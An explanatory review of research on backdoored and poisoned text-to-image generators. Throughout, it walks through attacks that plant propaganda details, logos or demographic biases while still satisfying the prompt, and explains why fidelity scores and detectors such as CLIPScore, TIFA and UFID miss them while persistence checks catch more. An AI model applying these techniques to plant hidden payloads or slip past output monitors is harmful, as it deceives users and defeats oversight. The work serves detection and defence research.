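# Attacks that keep the benign meaning of a request while adding harmful content

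## What these attacks are and how fidelity to a request is measured

An attack on a generative AI system can add something harmful to an output that still fulfils the user's request. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) tampered with an image generator and then asked it for a president writing a letter. The picture showed this, but the president was also bald and wore a red tie, as the researchers had arranged. They count this as political propaganda because an attacker could use the same method to favour a particular politician or party. A user who compared the picture with the prompt would find everything they had asked for and nothing that contradicted it.

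The bald head and the tie are the payload, meaning the content or action that the attacker wants in the output and that the request did not call for. Most unrequested content is harmless. For example, the image needs a setting for the president, so it may include a desk, a window or a carpet that the prompt doesn't mention.

Naseh and colleagues used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model is trained to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a character or a topic. Their trigger is a combination of everyday words, so a user can set it off by accident. Some attacks need no trigger. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), the attacker hides a company's logo in images that other people will use as training data, and the resulting model adds the logo to objects the user asked for, such as a backpack.

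Many backdoors do not preserve the user's request. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of backdoors in image generators into five kinds. A backdoor may return one fixed picture whatever the user typed, which most users would notice at once, or it may replace a requested object with another, such as a dog with a cat. The other three paste a patch onto the picture, impose a style, or add an object, and can leave everything the user asked for in place.

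In all these cases the victim is an ordinary user, or whoever sees the picture afterwards. A large body of related research covers jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and words a prompt to get a forbidden output past a safety filter. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, gave 11 image generators 669 requests for things like fabricated records and guides to dangerous actions, and the generators refused only 2.45 percent of them on average. An output faithful to a harmful request is itself harmful, but when the user is unsuspecting, an output can match the request equally well with or without the harmful addition.

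### Two conditions on the same output

An output is a success for this kind of attacker when it meets two conditions at once. Write x for the request and y for the output:

F(x, y) ≥ τ and H(y) = 1

F is the fidelity score, a number for how well the output matches the request, whatever the method. Whoever runs the check chooses the threshold τ. For example, LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, includes only pairs whose similarity was above 0.3, on a scale explained below. H is a harm test, equal to 1 when the output contains the payload. It must be separate because F compares the output with the request, and the payload is by definition something the request did not call for.

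Researchers who stage an attack know the payload, so they can look for it in the output. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a study of backdoors in image generators, tests for harm partly by asking a model that answers questions about pictures whether the attacker's target is in the image. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the payload appears.

Defending a deployed system is harder, because a monitor, a system that watches a deployed model's outputs or actions for harm, has to recognise payloads that nobody described in advance. It also has to keep its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags, low. Zhu and colleagues ran five existing safety detectors on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same formats. The detectors caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of the harmful images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6 percent of the harmful images and 5.5 percent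 of the harmless ones, so its flags gave almost no information about whether an image was harmful.

Another, Llama Guard 4, went from 14.6 to 43 percent when it received the prompt along with the image. The prompt probably wouldn't help if the user were unsuspecting, because the prompt would be innocent. Zhu and colleagues also built a method that checks an image against explicit conditions for each type of harm. It caught 80 to 91 percent with no false positives, so detection seems possible, though they wrote the conditions around the same categories of harm as the test images.

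### CLIPScore

CLIPScore is the usual fidelity score for images. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list twelve methods for making image generators safer, and eleven of them came with CLIPScore results as evidence that the generator still worked.

CLIPScore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar meanings lie close together. The embeddings come from CLIP, a model with one network for images and one for text. Its developers trained the two networks on 400 million captioned images from the web, pulling the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIPScore compares a text with an image using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, treated as arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the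 same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The score began as a way to grade captions. Most automatic metrics of the time compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same image, which is expensive and penalises a good caption for using new words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, compared the caption with the image directly:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

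Here c is the caption's embedding and v is the image's, each 512 numbers long in the version of CLIP they used. The "max" turns negative cosines into zero, although they never observed one. The 2.5 only stretches the cosines they saw, which ran from roughly 0 to 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. On three standard collections of human ratings, the score agreed with the ratings better than the older metrics did.

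People who evaluate image generators use the same formula, but they put the prompt in place of the caption and judge the image instead of the text. In one of their tests, Hessel and colleagues paired each image with its true caption and with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87.2 percent of the time, so it is fairly good at detecting text that mentions something missing from the image. A payload is the opposite case, because it is content in the image that the text doesn't mention. A caption can leave out half the scene and still be good, so a score that grades captions well should not be much lower for that omission. If the same caption were used as a prompt, the image would contain a lot of unrequested content, and the score should still not be much lower.

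A single embedding also has to summarise the whole picture, so it can miss small details such as a tie or a logo. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried using low CLIP similarity to detect backdoors and found that it mostly failed when the backdoor altered only an object or a style.

Three differently scaled measures are called CLIPScore or CLIP similarity, and papers do not always state which they mean. Li and colleagues use the unscaled cosine, as does *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025). A widely used software library multiplies the cosine by 100, as Lightning AI's *CLIP Score* page documents, and Yousaf and colleagues report values of that size. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, keep the original factor of 2.5.

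| Scale | Typical value | The same as a bare cosine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | about 0.29 | 0.29 | *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* |
| cosine × 100 | about 26 | 0.26 | Yousaf and colleagues |
| cosine × 2.5 | about 0.72 | 0.29 | Huang and colleagues |

Even after conversion, the values are only roughly comparable, because CLIP comes in several versions whose embeddings differ. Within one study, a cosine difference of just 0.03 can separate an image that misses its prompt from one that matches it. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* sorts images into three groups, with cosines below 0.23, between 0.23 and 0.26, and above 0.26, and compares these groups with labels from four human annotators. The labels mostly followed the same order, from "not aligned" to "fully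 aligned".

That paper is about jailbreaks, and it uses CLIPScore for a different purpose. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt that the filter would block, then measures how closely the resulting image matches the original prompt. *JANUS* (2026), another jailbreak paper, does the same. In both papers, a high score means that the attacker got the forbidden image. Backdoor papers sometimes use CLIPScore both ways. *Tuning Just Enough* compares clean images to the user's prompt and triggered images to the attacker's target text. Interpreting a CLIPScore therefore requires knowing which text the image was compared to.

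### Scores made of questions

CLIPScore has a more familiar weakness, which led researchers to look for replacements. CLIP's text network can treat a sentence as a bag of words and confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse", an example from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about images. The model receives the picture and the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", with the prompt in place of {text}. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes".

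An earlier method, TIFA, breaks the prompt into pieces first. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had a language model pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each, with the right answers. A second language model answers the same questions from the prompt alone, and the pipeline discards any question on which the two disagree. An image-reading model then answers the remaining questions by looking at the picture. The score is the share it gets right:

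TIFA = (questions answered correctly) / (all questions)

For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions include whether there is a dog, whether it is wet or dry, what it is doing, and whether it is next to the ocean or in it. Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between TIFA and human judgments, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA can also reveal errors that barely change CLIPScore. When Yousaf and colleagues tested a generator after a safety treatment, its CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 25.5, while its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6 because the model now got objects, colours and counts wrong.

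But all of those questions come from the prompt. Adding a banner with a hateful slogan to the beach behind the wet dog doesn't change the right answers, so the TIFA score may not change either. VQAScore has the same problem in principle, since the correct answer to "does this figure show a wet dog on a beach?" is still yes, though a real model's probability might shift a little if the banner is distracting. As Huang and colleagues note in their survey of such metrics, these protocols reward an image for each element of the prompt that it contains.

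The pattern has lasted. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer score, uses VQAScore's question word for word as one of its parts. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, assembled nearly 18,000 yes/no questions, between 2 and 20 for each prompt, and they concede that an image can satisfy every one and still look wrong as a whole. They added a second grader for that reason, a model that views the picture in one piece and deducts points. (A grader is any program, model or person that scores an output.)

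The same design also appears in reward models, where it may do more damage. A reward model is a grader trained on human preferences, and developers use its scores to train a generator or to select among its outputs. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), the reward model writes its own checklist of about 8 to 14 points before it scores an image, and its instructions require every point to be "positive and pass-oriented". An item such as "there is no advertising in the picture" would break that rule. If a grader like this gives an image full marks whether or not it contains the payload, training on its scores does not teach the generator to leave the payload out.

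Rubrics can also penalize additions. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) has negative criteria for things the generator added without being asked, such as extraneous objects, and each deducts 1 to 10 points depending on severity. The rubric writer looks at the finished image first, which seems hard to avoid because nobody can list from the prompt alone everything an image might contain.

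### What the output adds

In a short position paper, *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) make the general argument that scores of alignment between image and prompt measure only a lower bound, which is whether the image contains at least what the user asked for. They argue that what the model adds beyond the prompt needs a separate evaluation, which they call the upper bound. They divide these additions into three types. A bowl of apples may also contain oranges (an object), "a doctor" may always be a man in a white coat (an attribute), and "a man and a dog" may always show the man walking the dog on a leash (a relation).

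The paper uses the word "bound" figuratively, since it derives no inequality and reports no measurements. It also discusses a model's ingrained habits and doesn't mention attackers. The argument still applies directly to attacks, because a payload is also an addition, and a check for the requested elements misses it for the same reason it misses the oranges.

Counting additions is a weak way to detect a payload, because harmless additions count too. Suppose a prompt asks for 4 things, and the image shows all 4 along with 10 harmless, unrequested details. Recall, the share of requested things that the image shows, is 4/4. Precision, the share of things in the image that the prompt requested, is 4/14, or about 0.29. Adding one payload leaves recall at 4/4 and lowers precision only slightly, to 4/15, or about 0.27.

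That drop in precision, from 4/14 to 4/15, is tiny, and it would be just as large if the fifteenth item were a flowerpot. Precision can also rank an attacked image above a clean one. A sparse image with the same 4 requested things, 5 harmless details and a payload has a precision of 4/10, which is higher than the clean image's 4/14. One could give the payload a much heavier weight than the flowerpot, but that would require a harm test to decide which of the two is harmful.

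Not every addition is a sign of an attack, because images always contain details that their prompts don't specify, such as a doctor's appearance. Li and colleagues built a backdoor detector that lists the objects in an image and compares them with the prompt. It detected a tree that the user had not asked for but that had nothing to do with any backdoor. They write that treating all such deviations as evidence of an attack produces an "unacceptably high false positive rate". Their detector then checks whether the addition recurs when the prompt changes.

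### Counting outputs that meet both conditions

The relevant measure for these attacks is the joint success rate, the share of attempts in which the same output both passes the fidelity check and contains the harmful content. Many papers instead report a separate rate for each test, and readers cannot calculate the joint rate from those.

Take 100 outputs, of which 90 keep fidelity and 60 carry the payload. Ten outputs fail the fidelity check. If all ten of those also carry the payload, then only 50 outputs do both. If none of the ten carries it, all 60 do. The two separate figures are 90 and 60 percent in either case, and the joint rate could be anything from 50 to 60 percent. In general, if f is the share that keeps fidelity and p is the share with the payload:

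max(0, f + p − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(f, p)

With figures this high, the range is narrow enough to be useful. At 70 and 50 percent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent, so the highest possible rate is two and a half times the lowest. Multiplying the two figures doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the payload and the fidelity failures are independent, and often they won't be. A payload that takes up room in the picture may crowd out something the user asked for, which pushes the joint rate towards the lower end.

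In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues measure two rates on prompts that contain the trigger: an attack success rate for the payload, and a "preservation success rate" for the rest of what the prompt asked for. Because the rates are separate, a reader who has only these two numbers can calculate a range for how often both succeed on the same output, but not the exact rate.

Average scores are even less useful. A mean CLIPScore doesn't show how many images cleared a given threshold, so f can't be calculated from it. The mean that papers report is also often for clean prompts, because a backdoor's designer wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. A high score on clean prompts is evidence that the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger. Only scores on prompts with the trigger can help show whether the images it produces still give users what they asked for.

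When both tests use the same outputs, one can calculate the joint rate by counting the outputs that meet both conditions. Zhu and colleagues' graders already score every image on both. They rate it from 1 to 5 for consistency with the prompt, with instructions to ignore safety, and separately for how fully it realises the harm. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the mean consistency score was 4.64, and 94.62 percent of the images scored above 4 for harm. Calculating the share of images above 4 on both would require the scores of the individual images.

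## Backdoored image generators tested with CLIP similarity

If CLIP similarity is more sensitive to missing content than to added content, it should fall a lot when a backdoor removes what the user asked for and very little when the backdoor only adds something. Li and colleagues measured this in March 2026 for eight combinations of attack and payload. To detect backdoors, they first tried a deliberately naive method that flags any image with low similarity to its prompt.

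The defender works in a black-box setting, which means they see the prompt and the image but can't look inside the model, like anyone who uses an image generator through a website. They know what kinds of backdoor exist, but not whether this model has one.

The study covers four of the five kinds of backdoor described earlier, all except added objects. The object backdoor usually replaces a dog with a cat, the patch backdoor inserts a small picture of a tower, the style backdoor makes the image black and white, and the last returns a fixed image. Only the patch and style backdoors are additions, while the other two remove something the user requested, so a fidelity score has a fair chance of detecting those two.

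Five attacks supply these payloads, and they tamper with different parts of the generator. BadT2I trains the generator on doctored pairs of images and captions. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into embeddings. EvilEdit edits the layers that connect words to regions of the picture. PaaS misuses the personalisation techniques that people normally use to teach a generator a new object, such as their dog. VillanDiffusion produces the fixed image.

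Li and colleagues ran all their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator from 2022. For each payload, a language model wrote 200 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. Because a trigger doesn't always produce the payload, an image-reading model then checked the images for it. Images without the payload counted as clean, even if their prompts contained the trigger.

The samples are probably smaller than the 200 prompts suggest. The paper's percentages fit about 50 scored images per attack (44 percent, for example, is 11 out of 25). One image would then change a detection rate by 4 percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

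### How far the similarity falls

The similarities in this table are raw cosine values, averaged over images. The last column gives the share of attacked images that the naive CLIP detector caught.

| Payload | Attack | Clean images | Triggered images | Fall | Caught by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadT2I | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | 0.0003 | 44% |
| Black-and-white style | BadT2I | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | 0.0016 | 32% |
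| Dog replaced by cat | BadT2I | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | 0.0160 | 56% |
| Black-and-white style | Rickrolling | 0.3199 | 0.2917 | 0.0282 | 64% |
| Dog replaced by cat | EvilEdit | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | 0.0399 | 80% |
| Dog replaced by cat | Rickrolling | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | 0.0677 | 96% |
| Fixed image | VillanDiffusion | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | 0.0941 | 100% |
| Dog replaced by cat | PaaS | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | 0.1029 | 96% |

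(EvilEdit's detection rate comes from a second round of tests, because the first round used a different animal.)

The patch lowers the score by about 0.1%, and the BadT2I style lowers it by about 0.5%. Both averages stay above the 0.3 cutoff that LAION-400M used for its captions, as does the average of 0.3046 for BadT2I's cats. If the scores come from a comparable version of CLIP, a check with that cutoff would pass the average cat image generated for a user who wanted a dog.

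In the cat rows, four attacks all replace a dog with a cat, yet the drop in CLIP similarity ranges from 0.016 to 0.103, and PaaS lowers the score even more than a fixed image does. A cat is presumably about as unlike a dog in each case, so the variation more likely comes from what happens to the rest of the picture.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark of nine backdoor attacks, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, includes a preservation success rate. To measure it, a model that reads both text and images checks whether the generated image keeps the parts of the prompt that the backdoor doesn't target. If the backdoor targets the dog in a prompt about a dog on a sofa beside a lamp, the model would check for the sofa and the lamp.

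| Attack and payload | Payload appears | Rest of the prompt survives |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | 99.6% | 89.69% |
| BadT2I, object replaced | 40.30% | 82.19% |
| Rickrolling, dog replaced by cat | 96.80% | 5.50% |

Lin and colleagues found that images generated under Rickrolling nearly always show the cat but very little of the rest of the scene the user asked for. The missing sofa and lamp probably account for most of the fall in CLIP similarity. BadT2I keeps most of the scene, and its similarity falls only a quarter as much. Its backdoor also fires less often, which may have raised its average similarity if some of the triggered images still showed a dog.

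These two rates are separate averages, so they describe the images with the payload precisely only when nearly all images have it. The patch appears in 99.6 percent of images, so those images must preserve about 90 percent of the rest of the prompt on average. BadT2I's object replacement leaves 59.7 percent of images without the payload, and these could account for much of the 82.19 percent preservation rate. The images with the payload could preserve anywhere from 56 to 100 percent on average.

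For the patch, CLIP similarity falls by only 0.0003, which is consistent with the images keeping about nine tenths of the request. The payload is almost always present.

### Why an addition barely changes the angle

A toy calculation shows why the score is so insensitive. The sizes in it are invented, and real embeddings are messier.

Treat the embedding of a clean image as an arrow of length 1 whose cosine with the prompt is 0.32. Now let a payload add a component of length 0.3, at right angles both to that arrow and to the prompt's. The right angle to the prompt means that the payload has nothing to do with what the user asked for. It therefore adds nothing to the overlap between image and prompt and takes nothing away. It only makes the image's arrow longer, and by Pythagoras the new length is √(1 + 0.3²) = √1.09, or about 1.044. The cosine divides the overlap by the length:

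0.32 / √1.09 ≈ 0.307

A payload almost a third as large as everything else in the picture lowers the cosine by a little over 0.01. Smaller payloads lower it far less, because the calculation squares their size. A component of 0.15 leaves the cosine at 0.316, and one of 0.05 leaves it at 0.3196. A drop of 0.03 can be the difference between an image that matches its prompt and one that misses it. To cause that drop, the payload would have to be nearly half as large as the rest of the image (about 0.47).

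One can also work backwards from the measured scores to the size of the component. The fall for the patch corresponds to a component of about 0.04, and the fall for BadT2I's black-and-white style to one of about 0.10. The style's component is surprisingly small, given that the style changes every pixel. CLIP similarity between a picture and a sentence about a dog on a sofa apparently depends mostly on whether the picture shows a dog and a sofa.

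The model leaves out at least two things. A payload may cover up something the user wanted, which also lowers the overlap. Or it may be related to the prompt, in which case the angle isn't a right angle and the score could even go up. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the new component depicts, so a propaganda poster and a flowerpot of the same size would lower the score by the same amount.

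### Using the similarity as an alarm

Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 65.55 for the CLIP detector. F1 combines two rates. For a detector, recall is the share of attacked images that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that really are attacked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The CLIP detector's average F1 score is 65.55 out of 100, slightly worse than it would get by flagging every image when half of them are attacked. Flagging every image would give a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, for an F1 of 66.7.

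The average also overstates how well the detector handles additions, because five of the eight tests involve a replaced object or a fixed image. Its F1 scores are 50.00 on the patch attack and 65.31 and 38.10 on the two style attacks. Its recall is 44 percent on the patch and 32 percent on BadT2I's black-and-white style. In the BadT2I test it also flagged 36 percent of the clean images, so it flagged clean images slightly more often than attacked ones. Changing the threshold would trade missed attacks for false alarms without separating the two groups, because their scores overlap almost completely.

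Before BlackMirror, Li and colleagues knew of only one backdoor detector for image generators that worked without access to the model's internals, UFID. It changes the prompt slightly, generates several images, and measures how similar they are to each other, not how well they match the prompt. If a backdoor forces one fixed picture, the images should be nearly identical.

UFID works well for a fixed image. The average similarity among the generated images was 0.9446 with the backdoor active and 0.8167 without it, and UFID raised no false alarms. For the patch, the averages were 0.7667 and 0.7484. Images with a tower pasted into the corner vary about as much as other images because everything outside the corner can still change. UFID's average F1 was 72.29, and it flagged 48.78 percent of clean images.

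Both methods compress a whole image into one embedding, so Li and colleagues tested whether examining the image more closely would help. Computing CLIP similarity separately for each region raised the average F1 only to 71.12. They also asked an image-reading model, Qwen2.5-VL, to detect backdoors directly, and it reached 69.32. Examining a single image more closely helps a little, but it can't show whether an unexpected object is there because of an attack or by chance.

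### Checking whether the addition persists

Li and colleagues' detector, BlackMirror, gets this information by generating more images. The idea is that a backdoor will produce its payload again when the rest of the prompt changes, whereas an accidental detail usually won't reappear. Suppose a user asks for a dog on a sofa beside a lamp, but the image shows a cat instead of the dog and adds a plant in the background. The detector then works as follows.

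1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt (dog, sofa, lamp). An image-reading model lists the objects in the picture several times over, and the detector keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists (cat, sofa, lamp, plant).
2. The language model compares the two lists and treats synonyms as matches. The sofa and the lamp are on both, so the detector considers them safe. The cat and the plant are new, and the dog is missing. All three are suspicious.
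3. The detector deletes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random and generates new images, five by default. The trigger should survive this, on the assumption that objects which came out correctly have nothing to do with it.
4. For each suspicious object, the image-reading model answers whether each new image contains it.

The detector uses the probability of "yes" as the answer, as VQAScore does, and averages it over the new images. For a new object o, the stability score with N images is

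s(o) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability that the first image contains the object, and so on. For a missing object, the detector averages the probability that it's absent. It takes the highest score among all the suspicious objects and flags the image if that score exceeds 0.999.

This threshold is very strict. The cat scores close to 1 if it appears clearly in all five new images, and the plant scores about 0.4 if it appears in two. Even an object that appears in four scores only about 0.8, so the detector classifies it as harmless.

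The detector runs similar checks for patches and styles in parallel. It uses the image-reading model to check whether any region looks pasted in and to classify the image's style as one of six. If the prompt didn't specify a patch or that style, the detector checks the new images for the same thing. Here it only requires "yes" to be more likely than "no". The detector flags the image if any of the three checks raises an alarm.

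### What persistence adds

Without the persistence check, the detector flags an image whenever the lists differ. It then flags 93.06 percent of clean images on average, and all of them in seven of the eight tests, so a list of unrequested content is nearly useless on its own for detecting attacks. With the persistence check on, the false positive rate falls to 15.09 percent.

The full detector reaches an average F1 of 89.46 and a recall of 95.42 percent. The gains are largest where CLIP similarity did worst. Recall rises from 44 to 96 percent on the patch, and from 32 to 96 percent on BadT2I's black-and-white style. UFID still does better on the fixed image, with an F1 of 90.91 against the detector's 80.00.

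The false positive rate ranges from below 5 percent to 28.12 percent across the tests. The paper's text gives a rate below 5 percent for the object-replacement attacks, but its results table lists 14.29 percent for BadT2I and 10.34 percent for EvilEdit, and only the other two are below 5 percent. The rate is 16 percent for the patch, 20 and 28 percent for the two style attacks, and 28.12 percent for the fixed image.

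Li and colleagues repeated the tests with different payloads, including pixel art, an oil-painting style and another patch. Average performance remained good, with an F1 of 88.49 and a false positive rate of 10.96 percent. Detection was weaker for a BadT2I backdoor that turns a motorbike into a bike, with a recall of 52 percent. The comparison step may be responsible, because a language model that accepts synonyms could easily treat "bike" and "motorbike" as equivalent.

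A false positive rate of 15 percent is tolerable in an experiment where half the images are attacked, but real attacks are presumably much rarer. If 100 images out of 100,000 carried a payload, then at the average rates above, the detector would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 15,000 clean images. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The detector would also need about 25 seconds per request on the researchers' two graphics cards, mostly to generate the extra images. That's fine for auditing a suspicious model, but hard to justify for every picture a busy service produces.

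For BadT2I's cat images, raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 cut recall from 90 to 50 percent and left false positives unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 caught every attack but also flagged half of the clean images.

### Payloads that the tests leave out

A cat, a tower and a black-and-white filter are harmless stand-ins for harmful content. The angle doesn't depend on whether an addition is harmful, so this matters less for the CLIP results. BlackMirror is more affected because the stand-ins are large and easy to name. Li and colleagues say backdoor payloads are usually noticeable, and they use the repeated listing in the first step partly to remove trivial background objects. That step might also remove a small logo.

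Some payloads aren't objects. In Naseh and colleagues' example of a president writing a letter, a list of objects could include the tie but not baldness, which also doesn't look pasted in or belong to an artistic style. The style check has a similar gap. Its list of six styles includes all three that the researchers used as payloads, so the tests don't show how the check would handle a style that isn't on the list.

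The object tests also all involve replacement. When a cat replaces a dog, the detector can pick up either the new cat or the missing dog, but when an object is only added, it can pick up only the addition. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues includes adding an object as one of its five kinds of effect, but the February 2025 version shows only example images of it, without success rates. Backdoors that add an object are therefore the least measured kind, although they most clearly keep the request intact while adding to it.

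The persistence check also depends on a trigger that stays in the prompt after editing. Naseh and colleagues made their triggers from everyday words. If the image correctly shows what such a word names, the detector will count the word as safe and may delete it. The payload would then disappear from the new images, as an accidental detail would. Something similar could happen with the logos in *Silent Branding Attack*, which need no trigger and appear on objects that the user asked for. If the detector deletes a backpack from the prompt, for example, the new images may contain no object for the logo to appear on. Li and colleagues tested neither case, so these are guesses based on how the method works.

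Relying on persistence can also produce false positives. An image generator may draw every doctor as a man in a white coat, and the detector cannot distinguish a white coat that appears in all five new images from a payload. The stability score measures how reliably an addition reappears, and the detector has no step that checks whether the addition is harmful.

### Damage to prompts without a trigger

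The attacked images discussed so far all came from prompts that contained a trigger. Backdoor designers usually also report CLIPScore on ordinary prompts, to show that the model still behaves normally without the trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found that backdoors in the text encoder can change the model's behavior on ordinary prompts even when the average score looks fine.

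Their main example is Rickrolling with the black-and-white payload, this time in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The attacker wants black-and-white images only when the trigger is present. But the backdoor can damage the model's ability to produce that style on request, so a prompt without the trigger that asks for a black-and-white photo of a cat may return a colour picture.

To measure this, Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts that combine 20 subjects with six ways of asking for a black-and-white picture, such as "grayscale photo". They wrote another 120 prompts that combine the same subjects with neutral words such as "photo". They generated images for both sets with a clean model and a backdoored one, using the same random seeds, and scored all the images with an unmodified copy of CLIP.

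The scores hardly changed for the neutral prompts but fell for the black-and-white prompts, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). The worst-affected prompts lost about 0.10, a third of their similarity, which is as large as the drop that a fixed image caused in the tests above. The typical loss was smaller.

CLIP similarity detects the problem here because the image lacks something the user asked for. Standard evaluations miss it because they average over a broad collection of captions, very few of which ask for a black-and-white photo. If one prompt in a hundred did, and each of these lost 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.001. The original Rickrolling paper reported a fall from about 0.30 to 0.28, which doesn't suggest that one kind of request has stopped working.

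Chen and Zhu also compared the two text encoders directly, without generating any images. Their semantic drift score for a prompt x is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_backdoored(x) are the embeddings of the prompt in the clean and the backdoored encoder. It is 0 if the backdoor has left the direction of the embedding unchanged. On average, the black-and-white prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the neutral ones. For a backdoor with a blurry style as its payload, the ratio was 3.17, and for one that inserts a dog it was 1.50.

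Their explanation has to do with two goals that pull against each other during the attack. One drags prompts with the trigger towards the embedding of the target, "black-and-white photo". The other keeps ordinary prompts where they were. The target itself hardly moves as a result, but the space around it gets distorted. Write Δf for the shift that the backdoor causes in an embedding, x₀ for the target and δ for a small change of wording. Then, approximately,

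Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

where J describes how quickly the shift changes as the wording changes. The first term is small because the target stays put. If J is large, a prompt that is merely close to the target can still move a long way. Chen and Zhu checked this by swapping one black-and-white phrase for another, and the shift did change more than it did with neutral phrases. The changes also lay mostly along a few directions, which fits a systematic distortion better than random noise.

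The damage depends on the backdoor. With the dog payload, CLIP scores for dog-related prompts showed no significant change compared with neutral ones (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). A backdoor that trains only the embedding of one new token and leaves the rest of the encoder alone also did little harm to other prompts. Chen and Zhu didn't study backdoors in the part of the generator that draws the image.

A defender could in principle use this drift to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but they would need a clean copy of the encoder for comparison and would have to test prompts near the right concept. Removing the trigger may not repair the encoder. Chen and Zhu argue that existing methods that neutralise a trigger word leave the embeddings of all other prompts roughly where the attack put them, so a user who wants a black-and-white photo could still get one in colour.

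## Image generators biased in details the prompt leaves open

A prompt for "a teacher on a bicycle" specifies only a few things about the picture. The generator fills in the rest, including the teacher's age, sex, skin colour, clothes and mood, and an attacker can change these details without contradicting the prompt.

The payload may not even look like an addition. One picture of an elderly teacher harms nobody and could easily have come from a clean model. The harm, if there is any, comes from how often the detail appears across thousands of pictures. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, define bias accordingly, as a gap between two rates:

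Bias(c, a) = P(a appears, given a prompt about c) − P_desired(a, given c)

Here c is a concept in the prompt, such as "teacher", and a is a detail the prompt didn't ask for. The first term can be estimated by generating images and counting. The second has to be chosen, and the usual choice is the rate in a clean model.

There is some evidence that biased output from image generators can affect people's implicit bias. Sim, Brigham and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, after three studies in which 1,881 people used a simulated image generator whose output the researchers controlled.

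### Six planted biases

In the attack by Naseh and colleagues, the attacker knows what type of model the generator is and can add captioned images to its training or fine-tuning data. The attacker could be an insider, the company that runs the generator, someone who publishes a tampered model for download, or someone who posts images on the web for a developer to collect. The attacker wants the bias to appear only when a prompt contains two particular everyday words.

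The researchers suggest uses such as product placement, political propaganda, racial stereotypes and making people in pictures look sad. They measured six biases on two versions of Stable Diffusion. For each bias, they wrote 300 varied prompts containing both trigger words and generated 20 images per prompt with both the attacked model and a clean one, or 6,000 images per model.

An image-reading model, LLaVA, then answered yes/no questions about each picture, such as whether the person wears a red tie. On a sample of 500 images, its answers matched those of human judges 97.6 percent of the time for skin colour and 90.4 percent for a top hat. Fidelity was measured by the mean CLIPScore, with the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

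| Planted detail | Rate, clean model | Rate, attacked model | Ratio | CLIPScore, clean | CLIPScore, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Chinese person shown as old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Professor shown as a woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Yellow wall behind a president | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
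| Doctor shown with dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a four- to eightfold rise, which matches five of the six rows if 3.7 is rounded to four. In the sixth, the share of images showing an old person rose by a factor of only 1.6, because the clean model already produced one in 44 percent of the images.

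The CLIPScores never differ by more than 0.1, or 0.001 in cosine similarity. These scores come from prompts that contain the trigger, so they describe the attacked images. In the first row, the share of images with the payload rose by 53 percentage points while the mean CLIPScore fell by 0.1. Even allowing for rounding, the images that gained the bald head and the tie can't have lost more than about 0.004 in cosine similarity on average. Averages aren't enough to calculate how often an image both contains the payload and matches the request, but there is little sign here that adding the payload makes images match the request less well.

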